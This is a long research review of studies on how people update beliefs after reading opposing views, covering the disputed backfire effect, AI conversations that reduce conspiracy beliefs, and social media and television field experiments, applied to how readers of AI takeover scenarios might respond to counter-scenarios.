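This is always smaller than σ₀², whatever the evidence shows. Suppose someone estimates that the death penalty cuts murders by 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. They read one study that finds a cut of 20 percent and another that finds none, and give each a standard deviation of 20 points. Their best estimate rises to 12 percent and then returns to 10, so the measured change is zero. But the variance falls from 100 to 80 and then to about 67, so the standard deviation falls to about 8. This person has good reason to feel more certain. An opponent who started from a different estimate could feel more certain too, and both might say that their views had grown stronger.

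The essays in Miller and colleagues' studies are a partial test of this idea. People who had truly become surer might be expected to argue more forcefully, but those who reported polarization did not. People who reported more moderate views did write weak essays, which suggests that reports of becoming less sure are more informative than reports of becoming more convinced.

### A reader who goes from 30 to 28 percent

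Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI takeover before 2050 at 30 percent, reads *AI 2027*, and then puts it at 28 percent. When asked whether the story changed their view, they say it made them "more worried". A pollster would count them as alarmed by the story, but a researcher comparing the two estimates would conclude that it slightly reassured them.

They may simply mean that they are worried, which was already true at 30 percent. A difference of two points is also small enough to be noise, since few people could give exactly the same percentage twice. But there are several ways in which the reader could be right:

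- **Severity.** Worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. If the story raises the reader's rating of a takeover's badness from 5 to 8 out of 10, probability times badness goes up from 1.5 to 2.2, even though the probability fell.
- **Timing.** The reader may have moved the danger forward, from 3 to 10 percent for a takeover before 2031, while the total up to 2050 fell slightly.
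- **Confidence.** They may have thought before that any figure from 5 to 60 percent was defensible, and now think the same only of figures from 20 to 35.
- **Other news.** If reassuring news would have brought them down to 24 percent without the story, then the story raised their answer by 4 points.

Researchers could distinguish most of these possibilities by asking people, before and after they read, about severity, an earlier date and the range of plausible answers. Testing the last possibility requires a control group.

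### Reading testimonials and polls

When readers write that a scenario changed their minds, it helps most to know what they thought before. If someone who has warned about AI for years says that *AI 2027* made them more worried, they may only be restating their position. The same statement from a long-standing sceptic is better evidence, because loyalty to their side would lead them to deny it. An estimate the person published before reading is better still. Even believable testimonials cannot show how common such changes are, since readers whose views did not change have little reason to write.

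Polls include those readers, but their headline figures can mislead. When protesters disrupted town hall meetings about health care reform, Gallup and *USA Today* asked Americans whether the protests had made them more or less sympathetic to the protesters' views. Thirty-five percent said more and 21 percent said less, and the newspaper reported that the protests had fuelled opposition to the reform. But Republicans said "more" by 51 percent to 8, and Democrats said "less" by 39 to 17. When each party reports moving towards the side it was already on, the simplest reading is that people are stating positions they already held. Similarly, a poll in which worried people say an AI scenario alarmed them, and sceptics say it made them more sceptical, would not be enough to show polarization.

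People who answer "no difference" can also be wrong. Most Republicans said the accusation against Cornish had no effect on their support, but in the experiment their support fell by two points on a seven-point scale.

Graham and Coppock recommend replacing such questions with a pair. For an AI scenario, pollsters would ask readers what chance they give to a takeover, and then what they would have answered if they had never read the story. In the 20 comparisons, the estimated effect had the wrong sign in 3 cases with this format, compared with 12 when people were asked directly about change. SurveyMonkey tried the format on concern about COVID after a new variant emerged. When asked directly about change, 39 percent of people said they were more concerned, compared with 17 percent with the paired questions. The share who were less concerned also fell, from 16 to 8 percent.

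People still guess wrongly about what they would have thought. With the paired questions, Democrats estimated that the accusation had lowered their support for Cornish by half a point, but the experiment showed no effect on them. Republicans' support did fall, but they estimated the drop at about half its true size. When a text is so new that most people have not read it, researchers can avoid this guesswork by giving it to a random half of their sample and then asking everyone the same question.

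## Correction experiments and the disputed backfire effect

Experiments on factual corrections usually follow this design, which allows a direct test for the backfire effect. A 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the effect famous. Most later attempts to find it have failed.

### The Iraq weapons experiments

In 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For about half the students, the article also described the Duelfer Report, an official investigation that concluded Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion and no active programme to make them. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how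 far they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

The average rating was 2.4 whether or not students had read the correction. But among the 33 students to the right of centre, 64 percent of those who had read the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 32 percent of those who had not read it. Among the other 97, the correction reduced agreement from 22 to 13 percent. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the conservatives had thought of arguments against the correction, which left them with more reasons for their original view.

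The wording of the statement may have contributed, because it gives a reason why nobody found any weapons. A Bush supporter who had just read the correction could agree with the statement without disputing that investigators had found none.

Kristin Sainani, a Stanford professor, reanalysed the original data for a 2025 episode of the podcast Normal Curves. The article's statistical model fitted straight lines across seven political categories, and predicted that the correction would raise belief among very conservative students by more than a point. But the study included only four such students, and none had read the correction. Most of the backfire came from ten students who called themselves "conservative". The five who read the correction averaged 4.2, and the five who did not averaged 2.8. Nyhan and Reifler had not asked students for their views beforehand, because they thought people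 would stick to their first answer, so nobody can tell whether the two groups already differed.

In spring 2006, a few months after the first experiment, Nyhan and Reifler ran it again with 197 students, a different article and a simpler question. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler thought conservatives might have come to care less about the war, or the new wording might have left less room for argument. Among the students who called Iraq the country's most important problem, only eight were right of centre, and the correction had no clear effect on them.

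The same students read two more articles. One quoted Bush saying that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue, and some students also read a correction saying that revenue had fallen sharply. This correction did backfire among conservatives, 67 percent of whom believed the claim after reading the correction, compared with 36 percent of those who had not read it. A correction to the other article's claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on centrists and conservatives but had no detectable effect on liberals.

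Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, reports that two of the five experiments in the original research showed a backfire effect. The 2010 article concluded only that corrections sometimes increase false beliefs in the group most likely to hold them. Journalists and other researchers often cited the article as proof that corrections are generally counterproductive.

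### Larger experiments on political claims

The largest test came from Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, political scientists who expected to find backfire. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016), they ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrected claims on 52 issues, including Iraq's weapons. None of the corrections backfired. They told Poynter (2016) that they had tried hard to provoke the effect, choosing the most controversial politicians and statements and running experiments at the height of the presidential primaries.

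People's politics still made some difference. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a statistically significant move towards the facts on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives. The researchers detected no response on the remaining issues. If corrections did nothing, so many tests would probably have produced a few apparent backfires by chance. None appeared, which is good evidence that corrections on subjects like these usually help.

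Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated one of Nyhan and Reifler's later experiments, on vaccines. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) lists it among many failed attempts to find the effect, along with Guess and Coppock's three experiments. In some of Nyhan and Reifler's studies, corrections made hesitant people less willing to be vaccinated without strengthening false beliefs about vaccines, which would be a bad outcome for a health campaign but is not a backfire in belief.

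Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter to design a study that all four considered a fair test. Nyhan said in WNYC Studios' *Walking Back the Backfire Effect* that they corrected two misstatements Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign, when party loyalties might have been at their strongest. One was his suggestion in his convention speech that crime was rising. The correction made beliefs about crime more accurate among supporters of both candidates. In a later radio interview, quoted by Normal Curves, Nyhan said it would be "a terrible irony" if such evidence made him more committed to the backfire effect.

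### Worldview and familiarity

These experiments all tested what researchers call the worldview backfire effect, in which people defend a belief because a correction threatens their politics or identity. It should appear only among people who feel that threat. The familiarity backfire effect could happen to anyone, because a correction has to repeat the false claim and people tend to judge familiar statements as truer. They may later remember the claim but forget the correction.

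The study that researchers cite most often for familiarity backfire was never published. Ian Skurnik and colleagues gave some people a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine and gave others nothing. A review article co-written by one of the researchers reported that half an hour later, the flyer's readers thought less of the vaccine and were less inclined to get it. Sainani found a draft of the study in an internet archive, and its results do not support this. Readers rated the vaccine's importance at 3 out of 9, compared with 4 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups' intentions to get vaccinated were nearly identical, at 3.2 and 3.1. A later version may have had different results, but nobody seems to have a copy.

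A 2017 experiment seemed to provide better evidence. Students who had read myths and facts about the measles vaccine agreed more strongly a week later that vaccines cause autism than students who had read about something else. But Sainani noticed in the data that the comparison group had been much less hesitant about vaccines from the start. *Normal Curves* also reports that the psychologist Ullrich Ecker, who had once argued that backfire was a real danger, repeated the experiment with 383 people. The repeat, *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), added questions before the reading, used several questions for each belief, and found no backfire effect.

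Familiarity should matter most for claims that people have never heard. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) tested this by giving people fact-checks of unfamiliar claims. The first experiment found a small backfire effect a week later. But Swire-Thompson and colleagues report that, across the experiments, people who saw such corrections generally believed the claim no more than those who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

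### How an unreliable question can look like backfire

Swire-Thompson and colleagues propose that unreliable survey questions explain why backfire appears in some studies and then disappears. A question is reliable if people whose views have not changed give the same answer when asked again. Answers to an unreliable question rise and fall even when views stay the same, and some of the rises will happen to follow a correction and look like backfire.

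For example, suppose everyone's real belief in a false claim is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a correction lowers it to 4. Each time people answer, they are equally likely to be 2 points too low, exactly right or 2 points too high. Their first answer is therefore 3, 5 or 7, and their second is 2, 4 or 6. This table shows how far the answer appears to change:

| First answer | Second answer is 2 | Second answer is 4 | Second answer is 6 |
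|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

All nine combinations are equally likely, and the answer rises by at least 2 points in one of them. About 11 percent of people therefore seem to have become more convinced, although the correction lowered everyone's belief. Without a correction, people would answer 3, 5 or 7 both times, and 33 percent would show a rise that large. If the errors were only 1 point in either direction, the shares would fall to zero with the correction and 11 percent without it.

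Swire-Thompson and colleagues asked 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another to rate their belief in 21 false claims, on topics ranging from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made mainly from meat. Some people read a correction after each claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, ratings rose by at least 2 points in about 13 percent of cases with a correction and 24 percent without one. The second experiment gave similar figures. Such a rise was not significantly more common with a correction than without one for any of the claims.

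The claims with the least reliable answers had the most apparent backfires. The correlation between reliability and backfire was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Claims that people considered important did not backfire more often, and neither did claims they strongly believed, which counts against the worldview explanation. Unfamiliar claims did seem to backfire more, but people also answered questions about them less consistently, so it was hard to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of unreliable answers.

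Random error can also separate the averages of small groups. Sainani found a gap of 1.4 points between the two groups of conservative students. If individual answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about one out of 15 comparisons between two groups of five people. In large groups, most of this error averages out. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that worldview backfire has appeared only in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones. In an earlier review, they found that 81 percent of reported backfires came from single-question measures.

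Measurement error helps explain why similar experiments keep producing different results, but it does not fully explain the 2005 result, because the difference between liberals and conservatives was statistically significant in the whole sample. Low reliability can also mean that people have no settled view. Many people would probably give quite different probabilities of an AI takeover if asked twice, so a study of AI scenarios that relied on one such question could easily find backfires that did not happen.

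### Narrow conditions in which backfire may occur

Some researchers still think backfire is real but requires special conditions. One possible condition is that people care intensely about the issue at the time. This would fit Nyhan and Reifler's results if the war mattered more to conservatives in 2005 than in 2006. *Processing political misinformation* (2017) discusses this explanation but reports no worldview backfire in either of its two experiments. Wood and Porter's work during the 2016 primaries is also hard to reconcile with this explanation.

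Defenders of the backfire effect can reply that people may consider the gender pay gap important without feeling that a correction attacks who they are. Swire-Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people argued back in their heads, how closely a claim was tied to their identity, or whether the correction felt threatening. They also recruited ordinary online participants, who are probably less committed than activists. But most studies that reported backfire used similar samples, so the choice of participants alone cannot explain the failed replications.

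Autry and Duarte reported in 2021 that correcting a claim nobody has made can increase belief in it. If a newspaper announced that a mayor had not taken bribes, readers who had never heard the accusation might wonder why the paper mentioned it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) suggests that Autry and Duarte's corrections may have seemed odd in this way. That could explain why their results differ from those of earlier studies, but the paper did not test the explanation directly. This kind of backfire would not require strong prior beliefs or poor memory. It would also be unlikely in someone who reads a counter-scenario after the takeover scenario it answers.

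### Why false beliefs last

Well-known false beliefs can persist even if corrections work. In a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans, including 51 percent of Republicans, still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan now thinks such beliefs persist mainly because corrections wear off and often do not reach the people who need them, while politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims.

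The myth that Barack Obama was born outside the United States shows how the effect of a correction can fade. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. The certificate was stronger evidence than most corrections can offer. Some corrections work for weeks, but many fade sooner. Even right after reading a correction, people are usually still partly influenced by the false claim.

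The second problem is that fact-checks rarely reach the people who need them. Nyhan cites figures from the weeks before the 2016 election, when most Americans who used untrustworthy websites visited none of the main fact-checking sites. Of those who read an article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3 percent read the fact-check.

Changing a factual belief may also leave related opinions unchanged. Nyhan describes studies in which people accepted new facts and then assigned blame for them along party lines. He argues that it would help most to discourage politicians and other prominent people from making false claims, or from tying such claims to a group's identity.

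Similarly, readers of AI scenarios may find a counter-scenario persuasive and then return to friends and websites that discuss only the takeover scenario. A survey a month later might show little change even if the counter-scenario had changed their beliefs at first. The comparison is imperfect because these corrections concerned facts that people could check, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2035.

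### AI conversations about conspiracy theories

Most corrections are a paragraph long and the same for everyone. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand instead asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had an AI model argue against it in conversation. In two experiments, belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, and the reductions had changed little two months later. These effects are unusually large and durable for a persuasion study.

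*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this depends on people trusting a machine. The researchers told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, although everyone talked to the same model. The label made no significant difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. Everyone heard arguments against their belief, so the study could not show how much confidence would have fallen without them.

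Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, reported two further experiments in which they removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. Only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher took part. These are the average falls in belief on the same scale:

| Experiment | What participants received | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First (1,290 people) | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
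| | AI told only to inform | 11.6 |
| | AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| | Warning that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| | AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second (903 people) | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

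Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. The first experiment could detect only differences of roughly half the standard effect or more, so the other features may still matter somewhat. A single message did nearly as well as a conversation, which is encouraging for written replies. But the AI tailored each message to one person's stated reasons, whereas an essayist has to guess what readers believe.

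In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by about 13 points relative to an unrelated one, about two and a half times the effect of a typical text in Coppock's survey experiments. The difference looks larger in standard deviations, at 0.88 for the conversation and typically 0.1 for Coppock's texts and videos, because Costello and colleagues chose participants who already agreed with the claim and whose answers therefore varied less. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23 percent ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5 percent after an unrelated one.

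Belief also fell among people who were most certain of their theory and those who said it was very important to their worldview. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that arguing against strong beliefs usually strengthens them. Both newer studies measured belief only straight after the conversation, so the evidence that the change lasts still comes from 2024. All the participants started as believers, so the experiments show that believers can move towards the evidence, but not whether believers and sceptics who read the same material would move closer together.

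Before the conversation, Costello and colleagues asked participants whether the arguments they had heard against their theory were weak or unconvincing. The conversation's effect was 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in agreement. The number of counterarguments participants said they had heard made no detectable difference.

The correlation does not show that weak counterarguments make people harder to persuade later, because nobody assigned participants to hear weak arguments or checked whether the arguments were weak. People judge arguments against their own beliefs harshly, so those who are hardest to persuade would probably call even good counterarguments weak. The evidence for the correlation is also thin. Costello and colleagues tested it after seeing the data, along with many other possible influences. The result is statistically significant by the usual test,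 but the likelihood ratio is 0.84, meaning that the data are slightly less probable if the relationship exists than if it does not. To test whether weak counterarguments make people harder to persuade, researchers would have to choose at random who reads one first, then give everyone the same strong counterargument.

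## Field experiments that change what people see on social media and television

Most people encounter the other side's views over weeks, mixed in with everything else they read and watch, rather than in the few minutes it takes to read a correction. Field experiments imitate this by changing what randomly chosen people see in their social media feeds or on television. Most were run in the United States, where the two sides are Democrats and Republicans.

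### A month of opposing tweets

The main field evidence that reading opposing views can increase polarization comes from Twitter (now X). In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited the site at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying in advance what it would post. Each day the account reposted 24 messages from the other side's politicians, commentators, media organizations and nonprofit groups. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

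About 65 percent of the invited Democrats and 57 percent of the invited Republicans accepted. At the end, everyone rated their agreement with ten statements about policy on a seven-point scale, as they had at the start. These are the estimated effects compared with people whom the researchers did not invite. Positive numbers mean more conservative views:

| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
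| Everyone invited | −0.02 | +0.12 |
| Followed the bot all month | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Answered some of the weekly questions correctly | −0.05 | +0.31 |
| Answered all of them correctly | −0.14 | +0.60 |

Republicans became more conservative after following a liberal bot, and all four estimates for them are statistically significant. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but none of the estimates for them is significant. This is a backfire effect in one party, but not clear evidence of polarization. The difference between the parties is close to the usual threshold for significance, judging by the published estimates for everyone invited.

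The lower rows are largely the same result on a different scale, so they are weak evidence that people who paid more attention changed more. To estimate the effect on people who followed the bot, researchers divide the effect on everyone invited by the share who followed it. For Republicans, 0.12 divided by 0.57 is about 0.2. Only about 17 percent answered every question correctly, so the same division gives roughly 0.7 for that group, not far from the 0.60 that Bail and his colleagues got from a fuller model. The method assumes that the invitation affected only the group in question. The safest figure is therefore the effect on everyone invited, which is 0.12 points, or 0.11 standard deviations. That is about as large as the effect of a typical text in Coppock's survey experiments, but in the opposite direction.

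Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the backfire. The bots mostly shared messages from prominent political figures and organizations, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters, and some Republicans may have been reacting against elites. Others may have become more conservative because they saw more politics of any kind, or more messages from women and ethnic minorities. The experiment therefore tested exposure to mostly elite tweets rather than to the other side's best arguments.

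The payment also gave participants a reason to keep reading, whereas many people would normally ignore or unfollow an account that annoyed them. The result may therefore describe what happens when people put up with political messages they dislike, which they seldom do by choice.

### News subscriptions and friendly posts on Facebook

Levy (2019), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tried to make the experiment closer to ordinary life. Levy recruited 37,492 American Facebook users and invited random groups to subscribe to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, or four conservative ones, such as Fox News. A control group received no invitation. Facebook's algorithm then determined which posts appeared, and Levy did not ask anyone to read them.

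People were surprisingly willing to accept outlets that leaned against their own politics. Forty-five percent subscribed to at least one, compared with 56 percent when the outlets agreed with them. Even among people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative, 44 percent accepted opposing outlets.

The added exposure was small, though. In a subgroup whose feeds Levy could record, the invitation added 31 posts from opposing outlets over two weeks, while the control group saw about 2,166 posts of all kinds. Visits to the opposing outlets' websites rose by 82 percent, but only from an average of 1.7 to about 3.

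About two months later, Levy asked participants about issues that had been in the news, such as the investigation led by Robert Mueller. Those offered conservative outlets gave answers only 0.003 standard deviations more conservative than those offered liberal outlets. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 0.7 percent of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Levy also estimated the effects separately by ideology and found no evidence of backlash.

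Feelings about the parties did change a little. Researchers usually measure these feelings with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other was 0.58 degrees smaller among those Levy offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones. For people who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.97 degrees. In national surveys, the same gap grew by 3.83 degrees between 1996 and 2016.

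The largest change was in how hard people said it was to see things from each party's point of view. Levy suggests that participants learned the reasoning behind some of the other party's positions without coming to share them. That would explain why affective polarization fell while opinions stayed the same.

Another way to change someone's feed is to show them less from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to test this during the 2020 presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. For three months, Facebook placed posts from friends, pages and groups with similar politics lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 users.

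Like-minded sources fell to 36.2 percent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. Sources without a clear leaning filled most of the space, so the other side's share rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, or about 16 more items a day. Political content makes up only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user sees, so perhaps one or two of those items were about politics.

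Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of their eight main outcomes, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and none of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant. Users also became more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw. These results are good evidence against the idea that a modest cut in like-minded content makes people more moderate. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of opposing arguments, because users saw only a few more of them.

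### Fox viewers who watched CNN

Television allowed much more exposure to opposing views. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its rival CNN for a month. They looked for registered voters who watched at least 500 minutes of Fox a month and less than 30 minutes of CNN, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Of the roughly 800 they selected, 92 percent called themselves Republicans.

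Lempinen (2022) describes the procedure in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*. All 763 participants had said they were willing to watch a different network for at least an hour a week. Broockman and Kalla offered a random 40 percent of them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings during September 2020, and used weekly quizzes to check that they did. These viewers averaged 5.8 hours a week, or more than 20 hours in all. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction points out that Broockman and Kalla did not tell them to stop watching Fox.

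The two channels covered different facts as well as taking different sides. CNN reported at length on how severe the COVID pandemic was and how President Trump handled it. Fox concentrated on racial protests and reported almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than elsewhere. Broockman and Kalla call this selective reporting "partisan coverage filtering".

Afterwards, the CNN group was 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe other countries had controlled the pandemic better, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. They were also 6 points less likely to believe Joe Biden would end police funding and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They had a lower opinion of Trump and other Republican politicians, but they did not change party, and their views on race, climate change and policing stayed much the same.

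They also trusted Trump less and liked Fox less, but they didn't trust Biden or like CNN any more than before. People can evidently learn from a channel without liking it more, just as readers in the death penalty experiments shifted their views towards reports they thought poorly of.

According to Lempinen, most of the viewers had returned to Fox within two months and their opinions had largely reverted, but Kalla considers the later data inconclusive. The experiment also tested only Fox viewers, so it doesn't show whether CNN viewers' opinions would have shifted as much in the other direction. Broockman and Kalla would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been president, because they expected each channel to hide bad news about its own party's president.

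### Reordering posts on X

Newer experiments on X have looked at which posts people see first. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied hostile political posts. Without needing the company's help, they built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they scrolled. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party and support for political violence, and classed it as hostile if it had at least four.

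The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension changed their feeds only in the last seven. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts down the feed, so participants saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, chosen to match the participant's own politics.

Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and his colleagues compare each change to about three years of growing hostility between American partisans. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 percent confidence intervals that almost reach zero, but they point in opposite directions, as expected, and do not differ detectably between the parties. Hostile posts also made people angrier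 and sadder while they were scrolling, but this effect did not appear in the survey at the end.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, provide the strongest recent evidence about opinions. In 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media.

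About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. In this group, switching to the algorithmic feed made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Affective polarization and party identification did not change significantly.

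Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. Something similar might explain why a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram left political attitudes unchanged in another of Meta's 2020 election studies. Years of algorithmic feeds may have already influenced people's opinions and the accounts they followed, and a few months without the algorithm might not undo that.

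### The speaker's party and the speaker's opinion

People usually hear opposing opinions from members of the opposing party, so it is hard to tell whether they are reacting to the speaker or to the opinion. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI chatbot to separate the two. In the experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. The chatbot then took the role of a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with that position for up to four exchanges.

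Kim and colleagues measured affective polarization as the warmth people felt towards their own party minus the warmth they felt towards the other. The table shows the difference in degrees from people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them:

| Chatbot's party | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own party | 0 (baseline) | −3.1 |
| Other party | −5.3 | −3.0 |

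On average, talking to someone from the other party instead of one's own lowered affective polarization by about 2.6 degrees. Hearing disagreement instead of agreement lowered it by only about 0.4 degrees. In this comparison, the speaker's party mattered much more than whether the speaker disagreed.

The combination matters at least as much. The two unexpected pairings, an opponent who agrees and an ally who disagrees, lowered affective polarization by about 2.7 degrees more than the two expected ones. Kim and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but it may be the more reliable result, because the effect of an opponent who disagreed disappeared among participants who correctly identified the chatbot's stance. They suspect that effect came partly from their instruction to the chatbot to stay civil.

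The largest effect came from talking with an opponent who agreed, so people heard no opposing argument. They felt 4.3 degrees warmer towards the other party. Talking with an ally who disagreed reduced affective polarization mainly by making people 2.3 degrees colder towards their own party. Most people hoping to reduce political hostility would prefer the first result.

None of the conversations made participants' own positions more or less extreme. The effects on affective polarization had disappeared when Kim and colleagues surveyed people again at least four weeks later. Participants also found the unexpected conversations less satisfying than hearing an ally agree.

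Readers worried about AI already expect a well-known AI sceptic to write a counter-scenario. The same text might change their view of the two camps more if it came from someone known for warning about AI. The experiment gives no reason to think this would also change their estimate of the chance of a takeover.

### Why the results differ

Some of the null results are probably due to small doses. Levy's invitation added a few dozen posts to feeds that contained thousands, whereas Broockman and Kalla's viewers watched more than 20 hours of CNN. A larger dose makes an effect easier to detect but doesn't determine its direction. Bail's bots posted around 700 tweets in a month, and Republicans moved away from the views in those tweets.

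Levy thinks his results differ from Bail's partly because tweets from opposing politicians and commentators are likely to upset people more than posts from news outlets. News reports also contain facts that viewers may not have heard, such as infection rates in other countries. Formal models of trust describe how a reader who thinks a source is dishonest may learn nothing from it, or even take its claims as evidence for the opposite. Some of this distrust may come from lack of contact. *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* (2021) argues that people judge the other party's news outlets by inaccurate stereotypes, and that contact that challenges them can improve people's opinion of the outlets. However, Broockman and Kalla's viewers liked CNN no better after a month.

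A hostile tone could explain why elite tweets backfired. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts make people feel colder towards the other party, but the posts they added came from the participant's own side, and they measured feelings instead of policy opinions. Testing the explanation properly would require randomly assigning people to read the same opposing arguments in either a civil or a hostile tone. Tone does help to reconcile Piccardi's results with the Facebook study, because Nyhan and colleagues' intervention reduced uncivil posts by only about one a day, while Piccardi's extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each feed.

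The studies also measured different things. Bail's scale combined views on ten policy issues, many of which people may have held for years. Broockman and Kalla found their clearest effects on facts and current events. The University of St.Gallen suggests in a summary of the X experiment that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer. This cannot fully explain the different results, because Levy also asked about current issues and found no effect.

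The people who take part are not typical, which could bias the results either way. Fox viewers who agree to watch another network are probably more open to it than those who refuse, so the experiment may exaggerate how much an average Fox viewer would learn. Payment can have the opposite effect if it keeps people reading messages that make them angry. Levy suggests this may have contributed to the backfire on Twitter.

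Bail and colleagues' result may also be partly due to chance, since it depends on 316 invited Republicans. Levy found no backlash in a far larger sample, and the Fox viewers moved towards CNN's coverage. The Twitter result justifies caution about streams of partisan tweets, but it is weak evidence that beliefs will backfire whenever people read the other side.

### Long texts that people choose to read

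Someone who reads all of *AI 2027* follows one connected argument for an hour or more. In the feed experiments, people saw hundreds of short items and could scroll past any of them. Those studies measured the effect of changing what appeared in people's feeds, so an effect near zero could mean either that the posts persuaded nobody or that few people read them. CNN held viewers' attention for longer, but its programmes covered dozens of stories, so the experiment cannot show which of them changed anyone's mind.

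A bigger problem is that a long counter-scenario may affect the people who choose to read it differently from everyone else. If researchers paid a random sample to read it, the average effect would include many people who would never have opened it otherwise. If most of those people found it dull, the average effect could be small even if the effect on its usual readers was large.

Researchers could instead invite a random half of their sample to read the text and let them decide, as Levy did with subscriptions. This design requires a much larger sample. Suppose 10 percent of those invited read *AI 2027* because of the invitation, and their estimates of the chance of a takeover rise by 5 percentage points. The average among everyone invited then rises by only half a point. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the study would need about 100 times as many people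 as it would if everyone invited read the text.

A cheaper design would ask people which of several texts they would choose to read, and then assign the texts at random. Researchers could then compare the effect of a counter-scenario on people who wanted to read it with its effect on people who preferred another text. Participants would still know that they were in a study.

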